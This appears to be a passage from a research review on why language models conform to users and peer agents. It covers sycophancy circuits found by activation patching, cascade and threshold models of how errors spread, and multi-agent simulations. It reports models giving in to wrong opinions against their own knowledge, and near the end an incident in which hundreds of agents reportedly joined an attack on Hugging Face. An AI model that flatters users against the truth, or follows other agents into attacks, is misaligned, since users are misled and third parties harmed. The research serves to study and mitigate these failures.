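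If six peers each say "The answer is B", the head has six matches to attend to, but they don't necessarily have six times the effect of one, because a head's attention weights always add up to 1. If a single B receives 10% of the weight, six equally strong matches receive 40% between them. If a single B already receives 90%, six receive only 98%. So the effect of copying could level off after a few peers, whereas the simple copying rule adds the same amount for every occurrence.

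If induction heads cause conformity, the heads that carry the peers' answer to the end of the prompt should score high on both tests, and disabling them should remove most of the conformity. These heads should have little effect when peers describe an answer without using its letter or its words, because there is no token to copy.

### Separating an opinion from the answer it produces

Chen and colleagues looked for the heads that carry a user's wrong opinion and checked whether they were induction heads. The user wrote, for example, "I believe the answer is (B)", and the prompt ended with the start of the model's reply, "I believe the answer is (". The reply repeats the user's words just before the answer letter. Induction heads respond to this kind of match, so the design was likely to reveal copying if it occurred.

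The researchers took questions from 15 science, medicine and engineering subjects in MMLU and kept only those where the opinion changed a correct answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, at least one wrong option had this effect on 32.8% of the questions the model reliably knew.

Their main method was activation patching, which takes an internal state from one run of a model and puts it into another run to see whether the output changes. But when an opinion changes the answer from D to B, every component that helps produce the letter changes too, so patching any of them could restore D, even if it had nothing to do with the opinion.

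Chen and colleagues dealt with this by adding a label-swapped control. Suppose the correct answer is helium, option D, and the user suggests hydrogen, option B. The control removes the opinion and swaps the labels of helium and hydrogen, so the correct answer becomes B. The model's output changes from D to B in both cases. A component that retrieves the answer should matter in both, and one that carries the opinion only in the first.

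To measure the effect of a patch, they took Δ, the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, and calculated

recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_changed) / (Δ_original − Δ_changed).

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the original preference. If Δ is 4 without an opinion, −2 with an opinion and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

They patched the state of the final token, where the model produces its answer, one layer at a time. In Llama, recovery in the label-swapped control stayed near zero through layer 16 and jumped at layer 17. When the prompt included an opinion, recovery began to rise at about layer 12. The final token's state therefore contained information about the user's opinion several layers before the model retrieved an answer.

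### The heads that carry the opinion

Chen and colleagues then patched individual heads. Several heads before layer 17 had a strong effect when the prompt contained an opinion, and they call the strongest of these "opinion heads". Among early heads, the effect with an opinion in the prompt was only weakly related to the effect in the control (correlation 0.26). In later layers, the same heads tended to matter in both cases (correlation 0.85), as they would if they retrieved answers.

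When the researchers replaced the outputs of four opinion heads in Llama with those from the prompt without an opinion, the model's agreement with the user fell from 100% to 13.5%. Agreement started at 100% because they had kept only questions on which the model agreed with the user. They had to replace more heads in the other two models.

| Model | Last layer before the answer appears | Opinion heads patched | Agreement after patching | Largest accuracy gain from disabling one head |
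|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 4 | 13.5% | 44 points |
| Mistral-7B | 17 | 10 | 18.6% | 16.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27 | 10 | 23.0% | 17.8 points |

The last column comes from disabling each head instead of patching it. Disabling sets a head's output to zero, which removes everything the head does, whereas patching removes only what the opinion changed. Even so, disabling any one opinion head lowered accuracy on questions without an opinion by at most 6 points. Disabling a small set of them together removed most of Llama's agreement and barely changed its accuracy on those questions.

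These heads seem to carry a reference to the user's preferred option rather than the answer itself. Chen and colleagues took a head's output from one trivia question and put it into an unrelated one. With an answer-retrieval head, this made the first question's wrong answer noticeably more likely. With an opinion head, the effect was about a fifth as large. We would expect this if the opinion head passes on something like "the option the user named", which later layers can match to an answer only within the same prompt.

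### Comparing opinion heads with induction heads

Chen and colleagues calculated both induction scores for every head and classified a head as an induction head if it was in the top 5% on both. Seven of Llama's 1,024 heads qualified, and none of them was among its ten strongest opinion heads. Mistral had 15 induction heads and Gemma had five, and none was among the twenty strongest opinion heads in either model.

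This is good evidence that typical induction heads do not carry a user's opinion, but the copying score makes the test less independent than it appears. The score measures how much a head directly raises a token's logit. Chen and colleagues had chosen the opinion heads from layers where no answer was yet readable as logits, so the heads were likely to score low even if they copied the letter in a form that later layers had to decode.

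Olsson and colleagues found a head that may work this way in a model with 13 billion parameters. As the model processed the same sentence in English, French and German, the head attended to the word in an earlier version that matched the next word in meaning. It scored 0.85 on prefix matching but 0.20 on copying, compared with 0.75 and 0.89 for a head that copied text literally. The researchers suspect that later layers complete the process.

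Some opinion heads attend to the same places as induction heads. Five of Mistral's twenty opinion heads and three of Gemma's twenty exceeded the threshold for prefix matching, compared with about one in twenty expected by chance. These heads may be finding the user's letter by matching the words before it and passing it on indirectly.

Descriptions provide stronger evidence against literal copying. The user described hydrogen, for example, as "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of naming it. Chen and colleagues checked that a description never contained the option's letter or any of its content words, so a model that copied literally would have had nothing to copy. Eight of Llama's ten strongest opinion heads were the same as before, and the effects of the early heads in the two versions were closely correlated (0.86). All three models also gave in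 on a larger share of questions when the user described the answer than when the user gave its letter.

The result doesn't rule out that copying contributes when the letter is present. A description may also persuade by sounding knowledgeable, which would offset the loss of any copying effect. To measure the copying effect, researchers could add the letter to the same description and see whether the log-odds shift further.

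When the user asked only "Are you sure?", just four of Llama's ten strongest heads were the same as when the user proposed an answer, and the correlation fell to 0.27. Several of the new heads carried information about the model's original answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress that answer. Doubt about the first answer and attraction to a particular new one therefore seem to work partly through separate heads, which supports using a request to reconsider as a baseline in studies of peers.

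The opinion heads may respond to more than opinions. When Chen and colleagues compared Llama's base and instruct versions, they replaced the user's opinion with the bare statement "The answer is (B)". Seven of the ten strongest early heads appeared in both versions, although their effects were more than twice as large in the instruct model. In the base model, these heads passed on a claim that was attributed to no one, and there was no user to please.

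All of these prompts stated the wrong answer only once. When six peers all give the wrong answer, an induction head has five more matches to copy from, but the prompt also shows several speakers agreeing, which a prompt with one user does not. Induction heads could therefore contribute to conformity with a majority even if they contribute little to agreement with one user.

### Patching under a majority of peers

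Kumarappan and Mujoo patched activations in the same Llama model under pressure from a majority. When three named peers argued for a wrong answer, the average probability of the correct answer fell by 0.764. The researchers took the final token's state from the prompt without peers and put it into the run with peers, one layer at a time.

| Layer patched | Rise in the probability of the correct answer | Share of the gap restored |
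|---|---|---|
| 10 to 12 | about 0 | about 0% |
| 14 | 0.289 | 38% |
| 16 | 0.668 | 87% |
| 18 or later | about 0.74 | 96.8% |

Patching at layer 12 fails because later layers can still bring in the peers' answers from earlier tokens. By layer 18, almost all of the peers' influence has reached the final token, so patching there succeeds. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern in the same layers.

Kumarappan and Mujoo had no label-swapped control, so some of the change they measured may come from ordinary answer retrieval. But patching at layer 16 restored 87% of the gap, and Chen and colleagues found that Llama doesn't start retrieving its answer until layer 17. Most of the peers' influence therefore seems to take effect before the model retrieves an answer, as a user's opinion does.

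The same layers also mattered when a user, rather than peers, insisted on a wrong answer. On 50 science questions that required calculation, layers 14 to 18 accounted for about 90% of the recovery. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that users and peers act through the same circuit. They may be right, but they did not test individual attention heads. These five layers contain 160 heads, and a user's opinion and a majority's answers could pass through different ones.

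They also tested how a dissenter protects the model. On 50 questions with two wrong peers and one correct one, the probability of the correct answer averaged 0.842. Replacing the model's state at layers 14 to 18 with the state from a prompt with three wrong peers lowered it to 0.595. The opposite patch, from the prompt with a dissenter into the one without, raised it from 0.176 to 0.599. The dissenter therefore changes the state in the same layers where the majority has its effect. All three explanations predict that a dissenter will help, so this result does not distinguish between them.

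### Why attention is involved under every explanation

Besides its attention heads, each layer contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's state separately. Kumarappan and Mujoo patched the two parts one at a time. At layer 14, patching the attention heads' output raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.230, while patching the MLP changed it by −0.017, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They found no clear effect from patching the MLP at any layer from 14 to 18.

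This doesn't favor copying over inference or sycophancy, even though induction heads are attention heads. The peers' answers are in earlier tokens, the model produces its own answer at the final token, and only attention can carry information from one to the other. All three explanations require that information to reach the final token, so all three would involve attention.

The lack of an effect from the MLPs is more surprising, since a model could have used them to weigh the evidence at the final token. But patching the final token would not detect the weighing if the model did it earlier, at the tokens of the peers' messages, and passed on only the result.

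Finding out what the important heads attend to would be more informative. If they attend to the repeated letters regardless of the surrounding text, copying becomes a more likely explanation. If their attention or output changes when a peer gives a weaker argument for the same letter, the model is doing more than copying.

### Does pressure replace the model's knowledge?

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the correct answer from the model's internal state, on prompts without peers and applied it to prompts with peers. At the last layer, it identified the correct answer on only 18.75% of questions with named peers and on 1.5% when the arguments had the assistant role, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The pressure therefore made the state point to a wrong answer, rather than just making the correct answer harder to identify.

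This doesn't show that the model lost its knowledge of the correct answer. The probe was trained only on examples where the model was confident and correct, so the correct answer was always the one the model was about to give. The probe could have learned to read either. At the last layer, it probably read the answer the model was about to give, so a model that was only going along with its peers would produce the same result.

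Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder to see what had changed inside the model. This second network breaks an internal state into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. At layer 19, the features that weakened under pressure mostly responded to ordinary humanities questions, and some of those that strengthened responded to statements such as "all three agree". On 50 questions, the researchers reset the 100 most affected features to the average values they had without peers.

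| Features reset | Change in probability of the peers' answer | Change in probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Those that had strengthened | −2.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Those that had weakened | −15.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Both | −21.9 points | +3.5 points |

Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure suppresses the features of normal reasoning and does not switch on a separate circuit for sycophancy. When they reset both kinds of features, the peers' answer lost 21.9 points but the correct answer gained only 3.5, so most of the probability went to other wrong answers. This makes their conclusion doubtful, because restoring the model's reasoning should have helped the correct answer more.

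The labels are also uncertain. Kumarappan and Mujoo themselves count between four and eight of the 31 labelled features as responding partly to an answer letter or a subject. Some of the "reasoning" features were most active when the correct answer was A or D, so they may have weakened only because the model was about to choose another letter. Only one of the four features labelled as signs of consensus responded as expected to short test prompts.

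The researchers may also have looked for a signal of approval or copying too late in the model. Nearly all of the peers' influence has reached the final token by layer 19, so such a signal could have acted between layers 14 and 18 and then faded. The fact that resetting the strengthened features had almost no effect is therefore weak evidence against either explanation.

### Late layers and the user's expertise

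In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed the effect of a user's opinion later in the model. They used the logit lens, which treats the state at each layer as if it were the last and calculates the answer the model would then give. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the preferences with and without an opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. Chen and colleagues also saw no preference before layer 17 when they used the logit lens. The logit lens detects information only once it is in a form that directly affects the output, so it misses the earlier stage found by patching.

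Wang and colleagues also patched the state at layer 32, the last layer, which lowered Llama's agreement with the user by 36%. They describe this as evidence that late layers cause sycophancy, but the final token's state at the last layer is almost the finished answer, so replacing it would change the output regardless of what had produced the original answer.

Their results on expertise are more relevant to inference. Users who introduced themselves as beginners changed the answers of seven models about as often as self-described experts did, with differences of at most 4.4% in any model. A model that weighed evidence properly would follow the expert more. Wang and colleagues attribute the similar rates to the models not encoding expertise. In Llama's last layer, the average states for intermediate and advanced users had a cosine similarity of 0.997, where 1 means that two states point in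 the same direction.

The behavioral result counts against careful inference about the user, but the data don't fully support the explanation. The model's state just before a one-letter answer need not contain a description of the user. The model could encode the user's expertise in earlier layers, or at the tokens where the user mentioned it, without affecting the final state much. Other models responded to panels of experts and to stated accuracy, so the result may apply only to what users claim about themselves.

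The models agreed more often with a user's own belief than with the same belief attributed to somebody else, by an average of 13.6%. This fits sycophancy, though a model might also assume that a belief stated in the first person is more relevant to the question. The models' internal states changed more in the final layers when the belief was the user's own, but this may only be because more answers changed.

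### Two directions for two kinds of influence

Bito and colleagues compared the internal effects of social pressure and better-informed peers in Llama 3.1 70B. At each layer, they calculated

Δh = h_with − h_without,

where h_with and h_without are the model's states just before its first output token, with and without a particular condition. One difference came from naming the ballot and the other from telling the model that its peers had seen the room. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two differences, where a value near 0 would mean that the directions were unrelated.

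This comparison leads Bito and colleagues to suggest that normative and informational conformity may have distinct internal mechanisms. If so, inference and sycophancy would be separate processes in the model, even when they produce the same vote.

However, the two conditions also use different words. A sentence about visible votes and one about wall colours would probably move the state in different directions even if neither affected the vote. Using several differently worded sentences for each kind of influence could control for this. If the mechanisms are distinct, two sentences about visibility should produce more similar changes than one sentence about visibility and one about information.

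Another useful test would be to add each difference to the model's state in a new prompt. If adding the publicity difference raised conformity without any mention of a named ballot, that difference would be part of the cause. This model already conformed every time on the named ballot, so the test would need prompts on which it conforms less often.

Other research compares sycophancy with lying. According to Chen and colleagues, Pandey's *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) identified attention heads involved in both. Such an overlap would suggest that the model agrees with a claim while still representing it as false. This would favor sycophancy over inference as the explanation, since a persuaded model would no longer represent the claim as false.

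But Chen and colleagues point out that Pandey found the heads by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. That method picks out heads that respond to whether a statement is true, which may not be the ones that carry the opinion. To test whether the shared heads cause agreement in general, researchers could disable them when a user states a wrong opinion and again when the user states a correct one. If they do, the model should agree less in both cases.

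### Disabling induction heads under a majority

The most direct test of copying would combine the two main experiments above. Chen and colleagues identified induction heads but tested with only one user. Kumarappan and Mujoo tested with a majority, without examining individual heads. A researcher could disable Llama's seven induction heads while six peers agree on a wrong answer and measure the change in log-odds.

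The prompts should come in two versions, one in which each peer gives the letter of the wrong answer and one in which each peer describes that answer without using its letter or words. Literal copying can contribute to conformity only in the first version. Hu and Qu's paraphrases would not be enough for the second, because they kept the letter.

Setting a head's output to zero can disrupt the model for unrelated reasons, so replacing it with the head's average output over many ordinary prompts would be better. Disabling seven other heads from the same layers would show how much disruption to expect. Researchers should also disable progressively more heads in order of their induction scores because, as Olsson and colleagues warn, when two heads do similar work, removing only one can make it look unimportant.

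To check that the altered model can still read its peers' answers, researchers should ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether all the participants agreed. If they asked which answer Participant 3 gave, the model might need to copy the letter to reply.

| Effect of disabling the induction heads | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Smaller shift with letters, same shift with descriptions | Literal copying causes part of the conformity |
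| Smaller shift with both | The heads do more than copy tokens, for example by matching similar meanings |
| Same shift with both | Typical induction heads are not needed, though other heads could still copy |
| Smaller shift, and the model can no longer tell whether its peers agreed | The model has lost access to their answers, so the result favors no explanation |

The size of the change matters as well as its direction. Suppose six peers who give letters shift the log-odds by 3.0, and disabling the induction heads reduces that shift to 2.4. Copying by these heads would then account for about a fifth of the effect, and the rest would need another explanation.

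Researchers could use the same prompts to test whether the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found also carry a majority's answers. If disabling these heads removed most of the remaining shift, users' opinions and peers' answers would share a pathway. This result alone would not separate inference from sycophancy, because both require the model to process what others have said. Researchers could then vary the peers' stated accuracy and the visibility of the vote, and measure which one changes the heads' output.

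## How far a wrong answer spreads under each explanation

Most of the experiments described so far end once a single model has answered. In a group of agents, the models that answer next can see when an earlier one has switched to a wrong answer, so a mistake can die out, persist in a small share of the group or take over. Inference, sycophancy and copying each imply a different way for mistakes to spread.

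### Cascades under inference

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed that a group can settle on a wrong answer even if every member reasons correctly. In their model, people choose in turn between two options. Each person has a private clue and sees the earlier choices, but not the clues behind them.

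Suppose agents do the same and each clue is right 70% of the time. The first agent follows its clue. If the second agent's clue agrees with the first agent's choice, the second agent makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is balanced and it tosses a coin. When the first two choices match, they outweigh any single clue, so the third agent makes the same choice and so does everyone after it, which is called a cascade. When the first two choices differ, they cancel out and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

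For clues that are right with probability p,

P(first two both wrong) = (1 − p)(2 − p) / 2

P(first two both right) = p(1 + p) / 2.

With p = 0.7, the chance of a wrong cascade is 19.5% and the chance of a correct one is 59.5%, so about 25% of the cascades that form are wrong. An agent on its own would be wrong 30% of the time, so following others slightly improves average accuracy. But the mistakes are now concentrated in about a quarter of the groups, which end up almost entirely wrong, while the rest end up almost entirely right.

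A cascade of careful reasoners is easy to break because it rests on very little evidence. The first two choices multiply the odds of the group's answer by about 3, and later choices add nothing because those agents ignored their clues. If an agent has an opposing clue that is right 80% of the time, the clue favors the other answer by 4 to 1, so the agent should go against the group. Even an ordinary opposing clue can break the cascade if the agent shows it to everyone. The odds of the group's answer then fall to 1.3 to 1, and the next agent follows its own clue again.

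Agents that reason less carefully would be harder to correct. Hu and Qu suggested that models may count repeated statements as independent evidence. If ten agents agreed, such a model would put the odds that they were right at about 4,800 to 1, and one new clue would barely change those odds.

### Thresholds under sycophancy

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter described people who join a riot once enough others have joined. Suppose that 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 starts, the person with a threshold of 1 follows, and so on until all 100 take part. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would follow the first person, although the two crowds are almost identical.

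A sycophantic agent's threshold for switching depends on its prior certainty and on how much it values each peer's approval. If each peer who would approve of the wrong answer adds 0.5 to that answer's log-odds, an agent that is 90% sure of the right answer switches after five peers, and one that is 99% sure switches after ten. Peers count only if the agent cares about their approval and expects them to see its answer. One team leader who is wrong could therefore lead more agents to the wrong answer than several strangers could.

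The agent's own estimate of the truth does not change, so the wrong answer should lose support once the audience leaves or the vote becomes secret. Removing only the agent that first gave the wrong answer may not be enough, because the others still watch one another. If Granovetter's rioters could also drop out, removing the instigator would end the riot. The person with a threshold of 99 would see only 98 others and leave, then the person with a threshold of 98 would leave, and so on. But if the other 99 people all had a threshold of five, nobody would leave.

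### An urn model of copying

For a model that copies, only the context matters. Think of the context as an urn with one ball for each answer in it. With probability c, the next agent draws a ball and repeats that answer. Otherwise it answers for itself, with its usual error rate e. If s is the share of wrong answers in the context,

P(next answer wrong) = (1 − c)e + cs.

With n answers already in the context, the next one changes the share by an expected

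(1 − c)(e − s) / (n + 1).

This is negative whenever s is above e, so the share of wrong answers drifts back towards the agents' own error rate. The drift can be slow. Suppose that agents are wrong 10% of the time on their own, copy with strength c = 0.8 and start with ten planted wrong answers. The next answer has an 82% chance of being wrong. The expected wrong share is still 67% after 100 answers and 46% after 1,000. There would be no drift only if c were 1, meaning that agents never answered for themselves.

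Proportional copying like this has no tipping point. A tipping point requires agents to respond more than proportionally to the share of wrong answers in the context. Below some share, the next answer must be wrong less often than the answers already there, and above that share, more often. The group then moves away from that share in either direction.

The copying rule from earlier sections adds a fixed amount κ to an answer's log-odds each time that answer occurs, so it can produce a response that is steeper than proportional. For an agent that starts undecided between two options, this happens when κ times the number of answers exceeds 2. If κ is 0.5, five answers are enough. A tipping point therefore rules out proportional copying but not copying in general.

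### How many wrong peers it takes

Kumarappan and Mujoo ran experiments that provide curves to compare with these models. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with four, five or six peers, varied how many argued for the wrong answer while the rest argued for the correct one, and again measured yield.

| Peers who are wrong | Yield, user message | Yield, assistant role | Yield, tool role |
|---|---|---|---|
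| 2 of 4 | under 13% | 6.5% | 12.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 12.75% | 60.25% | 76.75% |
| 4 of 5 | 16.5% | 71.0% | 87.0% |
| 3 of 3 | 75.75% | 97.75% | 98.0% |

When the peers' answers came in a user message, the model rarely gave in unless the group was unanimous. It yielded 12.75% of the time when three of four peers were wrong and 80.25% when all four were. With six peers, it yielded 20.0% of the time with one dissenter and 78.0% with none. When the answers came in assistant or tool messages, a majority was enough to make it yield.

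Proportional copying cannot produce these curves. Replacing one of three wrong peers with a correct one lowers the share of wrong peers by a third, so yield should fall by at most 33 points. It fell by 70.5 points in the user message and by more than 50 points in the other two roles.

The log-odds version of copying depends only on the wrong answer's lead over the right one. It therefore predicts the same yield when four peers are wrong with no dissenter and when five are wrong with one dissenter, since the lead is four in both cases. But yield in the user message was 80.25% in the first case and 20.0% in the second. In the assistant role, it was 97.5% and 74.25%.

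Simple inference has the same difficulty, because the evidence from equally reliable, independent peers also depends only on the lead when there are two options. But these peers gave reasons, and one good argument for the correct answer may outweigh several bad ones. Sycophancy could explain the jump at unanimity if the model mainly avoids being the only one to disagree. Part of the jump may also come from the closing line stating that all the models agree, since adding that line to unlabelled perspectives sharply raised yield.

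The curves also suggest what would happen to a wrong answer in a group. If every agent responded like this model and all of them answered again after reading the others, the wrong answer could spread only where yield was higher than the share of wrong peers. The mistake would shrink quickly in the user message and slowly in the assistant role, because yield in both was below that share at every point measured. In the tool role, yield was 44.25% with three of five peers wrong and 71.25% with four of six, so the wrong answer would start to spread once the share of wrong peers passed a threshold somewhere between 60% and 67%.

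That calculation treats yield as each agent's chance of giving in. If the agents are identical copies, a yield of 80% could instead mean that all of them give in on four questions out of five. A unanimous mistake would then persist on those questions and disappear on the rest. Yield also measures an internal state, which may not always match the answer the model would give.

### When a correct dissenter helps

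In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, replacing one of seven wrong peers with a correct one barely changed average conformity, but that average combines models that reacted in opposite ways. The next table gives conformity as the researchers replaced more of the wrong peers.

| Correct peers out of seven | Models up to 4 billion parameters | 7 to 14 billion | 27 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
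| 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The largest models conformed less with each correct peer added. The smaller models changed little until the correct peers approached a majority. Qwen2.5-7B conformed 9.6 points more with one dissenter than with none.

The effect of a dissenter also depended on group labels. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.7% without a dissenter, 16.4% with a correct dissenter from that group and 21.4% with one from the other group. When the majority belonged to the other group, conformity was 7.6% without a dissenter, 8.3% with one from the majority's group and 5.2% with one from the model's own group. A dissenter from the majority's group therefore made no clear difference in either case, while one from the opposite group raised conformity to the model's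 own group and lowered conformity to the other group.

Being outnumbered is not enough to explain the difference between this result and the 70-point drop. The dissenter in *LLMs Trust Their Own* faced six opponents instead of two, but Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter still lowered yield from 78.0% to 20.0% when five peers disagreed with it. The choice of model is not an obvious explanation either, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was among the 12 models in *LLMs Trust Their Own*.

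The prompts differ more. Kumarappan and Mujoo's dissenter gave an argument or at least said that it disagreed. The dissenter in *LLMs Trust Their Own* gave only a letter, on the fourth of seven lines, and three more wrong letters followed, so a model could easily overlook it. *LLMs Trust Their Own* also found much less conformity for a dissenter to remove.

Researchers could separate these causes by testing one model on the same questions, varying whether the answers come with arguments and whether the disagreement is stated explicitly. They should also vary the dissenter's position in the list and leave out the closing line about agreement. If stating the disagreement restored most of the effect, attention to the split would matter more than the reasons.

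None of the three rules, as written, allows a correct dissenter to increase conformity, but inference can if it includes some chance that the peers are playing a trick. In the earlier example, where that chance was 5%, seven unanimous peers multiply the odds of their answer by only 19. If one of the seven disagrees, they cannot all be playing the same trick, and the other six multiply the odds by about 59,000. Real suspicions are vaguer than this, but disagreement can make the rest of a group look more honest. This would not explain why a dissenter from the opposite group had more effect than one from the majority's own group.

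### Populations of agents

The studies above used scripted peer answers. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) instead simulated groups of language-model agents that each supported one of two opinions, such as renewable energy or fossil fuels. At each step, the researchers picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, not even of their own previous opinion.

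Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, one curve described most of the responses well:

P(A) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}.

Here m is the share of agents supporting A minus the share supporting B. The bias h is positive if the model prefers A, and β measures how strongly it follows the majority. A group can remain on the side its members do not prefer if β is greater than 1 and the bias is small enough:

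|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) arctanh √(1 − 1/β).

For example, if β is 2 and h is 0.2, an agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses A 69% of the time. If more than about 72% of the group supports B at the start, the group still settles at about 94% support for B. If support for B starts lower, nearly everyone ends up supporting A.

In simulations with 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, evenly divided groups always moved towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". When 90% of the agents started out supporting biological sex classification, almost every group stayed with it. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels always ended up supporting renewable energy. According to the fitted curves, Gemma could get stuck on its less preferred side for more than 60% of the opinion pairs, compared with about 60% for a Gemini 2.5 model and about 30% for GPT-5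 Mini.

De Marzo and colleagues then added agents that never changed their opinion, and later removed them. With 35 of these stubborn agents among 50 ordinary ones, the group changed sides on the gender question and did not change back after the stubborn agents were removed. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For the most easily trapped opinions, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group could be enough to cause a lasting change.

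The lasting change rules out proportional copying, under which a group always drifts back. It does not separate the other possibilities. In log-odds, the fitted curve becomes

log-odds of A = 2βh + (2β/N)(N_A − N_B),

where N is the number of agents and N_A and N_B are the numbers supporting each opinion. This is the log-odds copying rule with κ = 2β/N. It is also the inference rule for a model that treats every opinion as equally strong, independent evidence, and the sycophancy rule if each supporter's approval has the same value. One curve therefore fits all three.

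The design also encouraged conformity. The agents had no memories, so they had no earlier position to defend, and their prompt contained little except other agents' opinions. An opinion counts as "misaligned" here if it opposes the group's own preference, and it may be no worse by human standards. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models followed the majority more closely, whereas the largest models in *LLMs Trust Their Own* conformed least. This may be because larger models can answer more factual questions themselves, but a choice between opinions has no correct answer for them to know.

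A model's chance of switching its answer can rise steeply with peer disagreement even when the prompt doesn't repeat the peers' answers. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, assigned a model a "Yes" or "No" answer on green energy, vaccination or responsible AI, then told it what percentage of its ten peers had answered the opposite. The chance of switching followed an S-shaped curve. Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, usually needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it switched, while GPT-4o-mini could switch when only a minority disagreed.

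The prompt described the peers' answers only as "the opposite" or "the same" and gave a percentage for each. The opposing answer therefore appeared in the prompt no more often when 90% of peers supported it than when 10% did, so literal copying could not have produced the curve, although either inference or sycophancy could have. The prompt also told the model to take its peers' responses into account, so the model may have switched some of its answers because it was following that instruction.

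The threshold in Gemini depended on the direction of the change. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert found that core values were hard to give up but easy to adopt, and that some other attitudes showed the reverse. In a group, a low threshold for adopting an answer helps it spread only if the threshold for leaving it is higher. If agents on both sides switched whenever a minority disagreed with them, they would keep switching back and forth, and the group would not settle on either answer.

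The main evidence on questions with a correct answer comes from *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that the website Snopes had fact-checked. For up to ten rounds, each agent saw the verdicts, confidence scores and reasons of two to six neighbours. In most versions, a formula calculated each agent's next verdict from its own answer and its neighbours', so those results partly reflect the formula. In one version, the agents responded to the text alone.

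In that version, groups of GPT-4o agents with two neighbours each were right 71% of the time and took an average of 6.9 rounds to agree. With six neighbours each, they were right 76% of the time and took 5.0 rounds. More contact therefore sped up agreement and may have improved accuracy, though Han and colleagues say only that standard errors were below 9 points. GPT-4o was right 70% of the time on its own.

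They also found that more connections and less weight on an agent's own answer produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence. This is the risk in the cascade model, where groups are right slightly more often but their members make the same mistakes. However, the formula contributed to these results, and the models' stated confidence may not match their accuracy.

It is hard to isolate an agent that can read its neighbours. Fully connected groups of GPT-4o agreed fastest, after an average of 2.9 rounds, when the formula was set to ignore neighbours completely. The agents could still read the other verdicts before giving their own, so the influence probably came through the text.

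### One deviant agent among many

About 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, according to an investigation published that August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The count alone does not show why they joined. The three group models predict different ways a single deviant agent could recruit others.

Under inference, a wrong answer spreads further when it comes early. In the cascade example, suppose a deviant agent speaks first and always gives the wrong answer, and the others take it for an ordinary peer. The second agent then follows it 65% of the time, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 25% to about 74%. If the deviant speaks only after the others have settled on the right answer, it can persuade the next agent only if that agent's own clue is also wrong. The best defence is evidence, such as a test that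 anyone can run or proof that the deviant is unreliable.

Under sycophancy, the deviant recruits agents that value its approval and are already close to their thresholds. It can then reach more confident agents through them. A deviant that nobody wants to please would recruit no one, even if it posted constantly.

Under copying, an agent can spread a wrong answer by posting it constantly. Suppose that 20 agents are equally active, that one of them is always wrong, and that the others have the error rate of 10% and copying strength of 0.8 used above. In the long run, the others are wrong 25% of the time. The one agent more than doubles their error rate but never takes over, and the rate slowly falls if that agent stops posting. If agents responded more steeply to the opinions they see, extra posts could push the group past a tipping point. As De Marzo and colleagues point out, agents react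 to the opinions they see, so a minority that posts more than its share can have the effect of a majority.

| Measure | Inference | Sycophancy | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the deviant's messages but leave its followers' | Little change, unless agents learn that the followers relied on the deviant | Change only if the deviant no longer seems to be watching | Improvement in proportion to the wrong answers deleted |
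| Make votes secret but still show the other agents' answers | No change | Agents return to their own answers | No change |
| Add a correct dissenter | Helps if the dissenter is credible or has evidence | Helps if its approval matters or agents dislike being alone | Small improvement, unless the group is near a tipping point |

Deleting messages works best early. Once other agents have repeated the wrong answer, their messages continue to spread it, and agents with memories may still act on what they have read. Removing every wrong answer, including the followers', would help most under copying, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong.

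Adding a dissenter may also fail for reasons that the table leaves out. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, a correct peer from another group made models more likely to follow their own group's mistake. Safety credentials had a larger effect. Models with a credential followed a wrong majority with the same credential 23.5% of the time. This rose to 35.8% when a peer without the credential disagreed and was correct. A company that uses another developer's model to check its own agents could have the same problem if the prompt labels the checker as an outsider.

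Collecting every agent's answer before showing it the others', as *LLMs Trust Their Own* recommends, prevents the initial spread under all three explanations. It also preserves information that a cascade loses. If seven agents each have an independent clue that is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 87% of the time, compared with 75% for a cascade. The advantage shrinks if the agents are copies of one model, because copies tend to make the same mistakes even when they never communicate.

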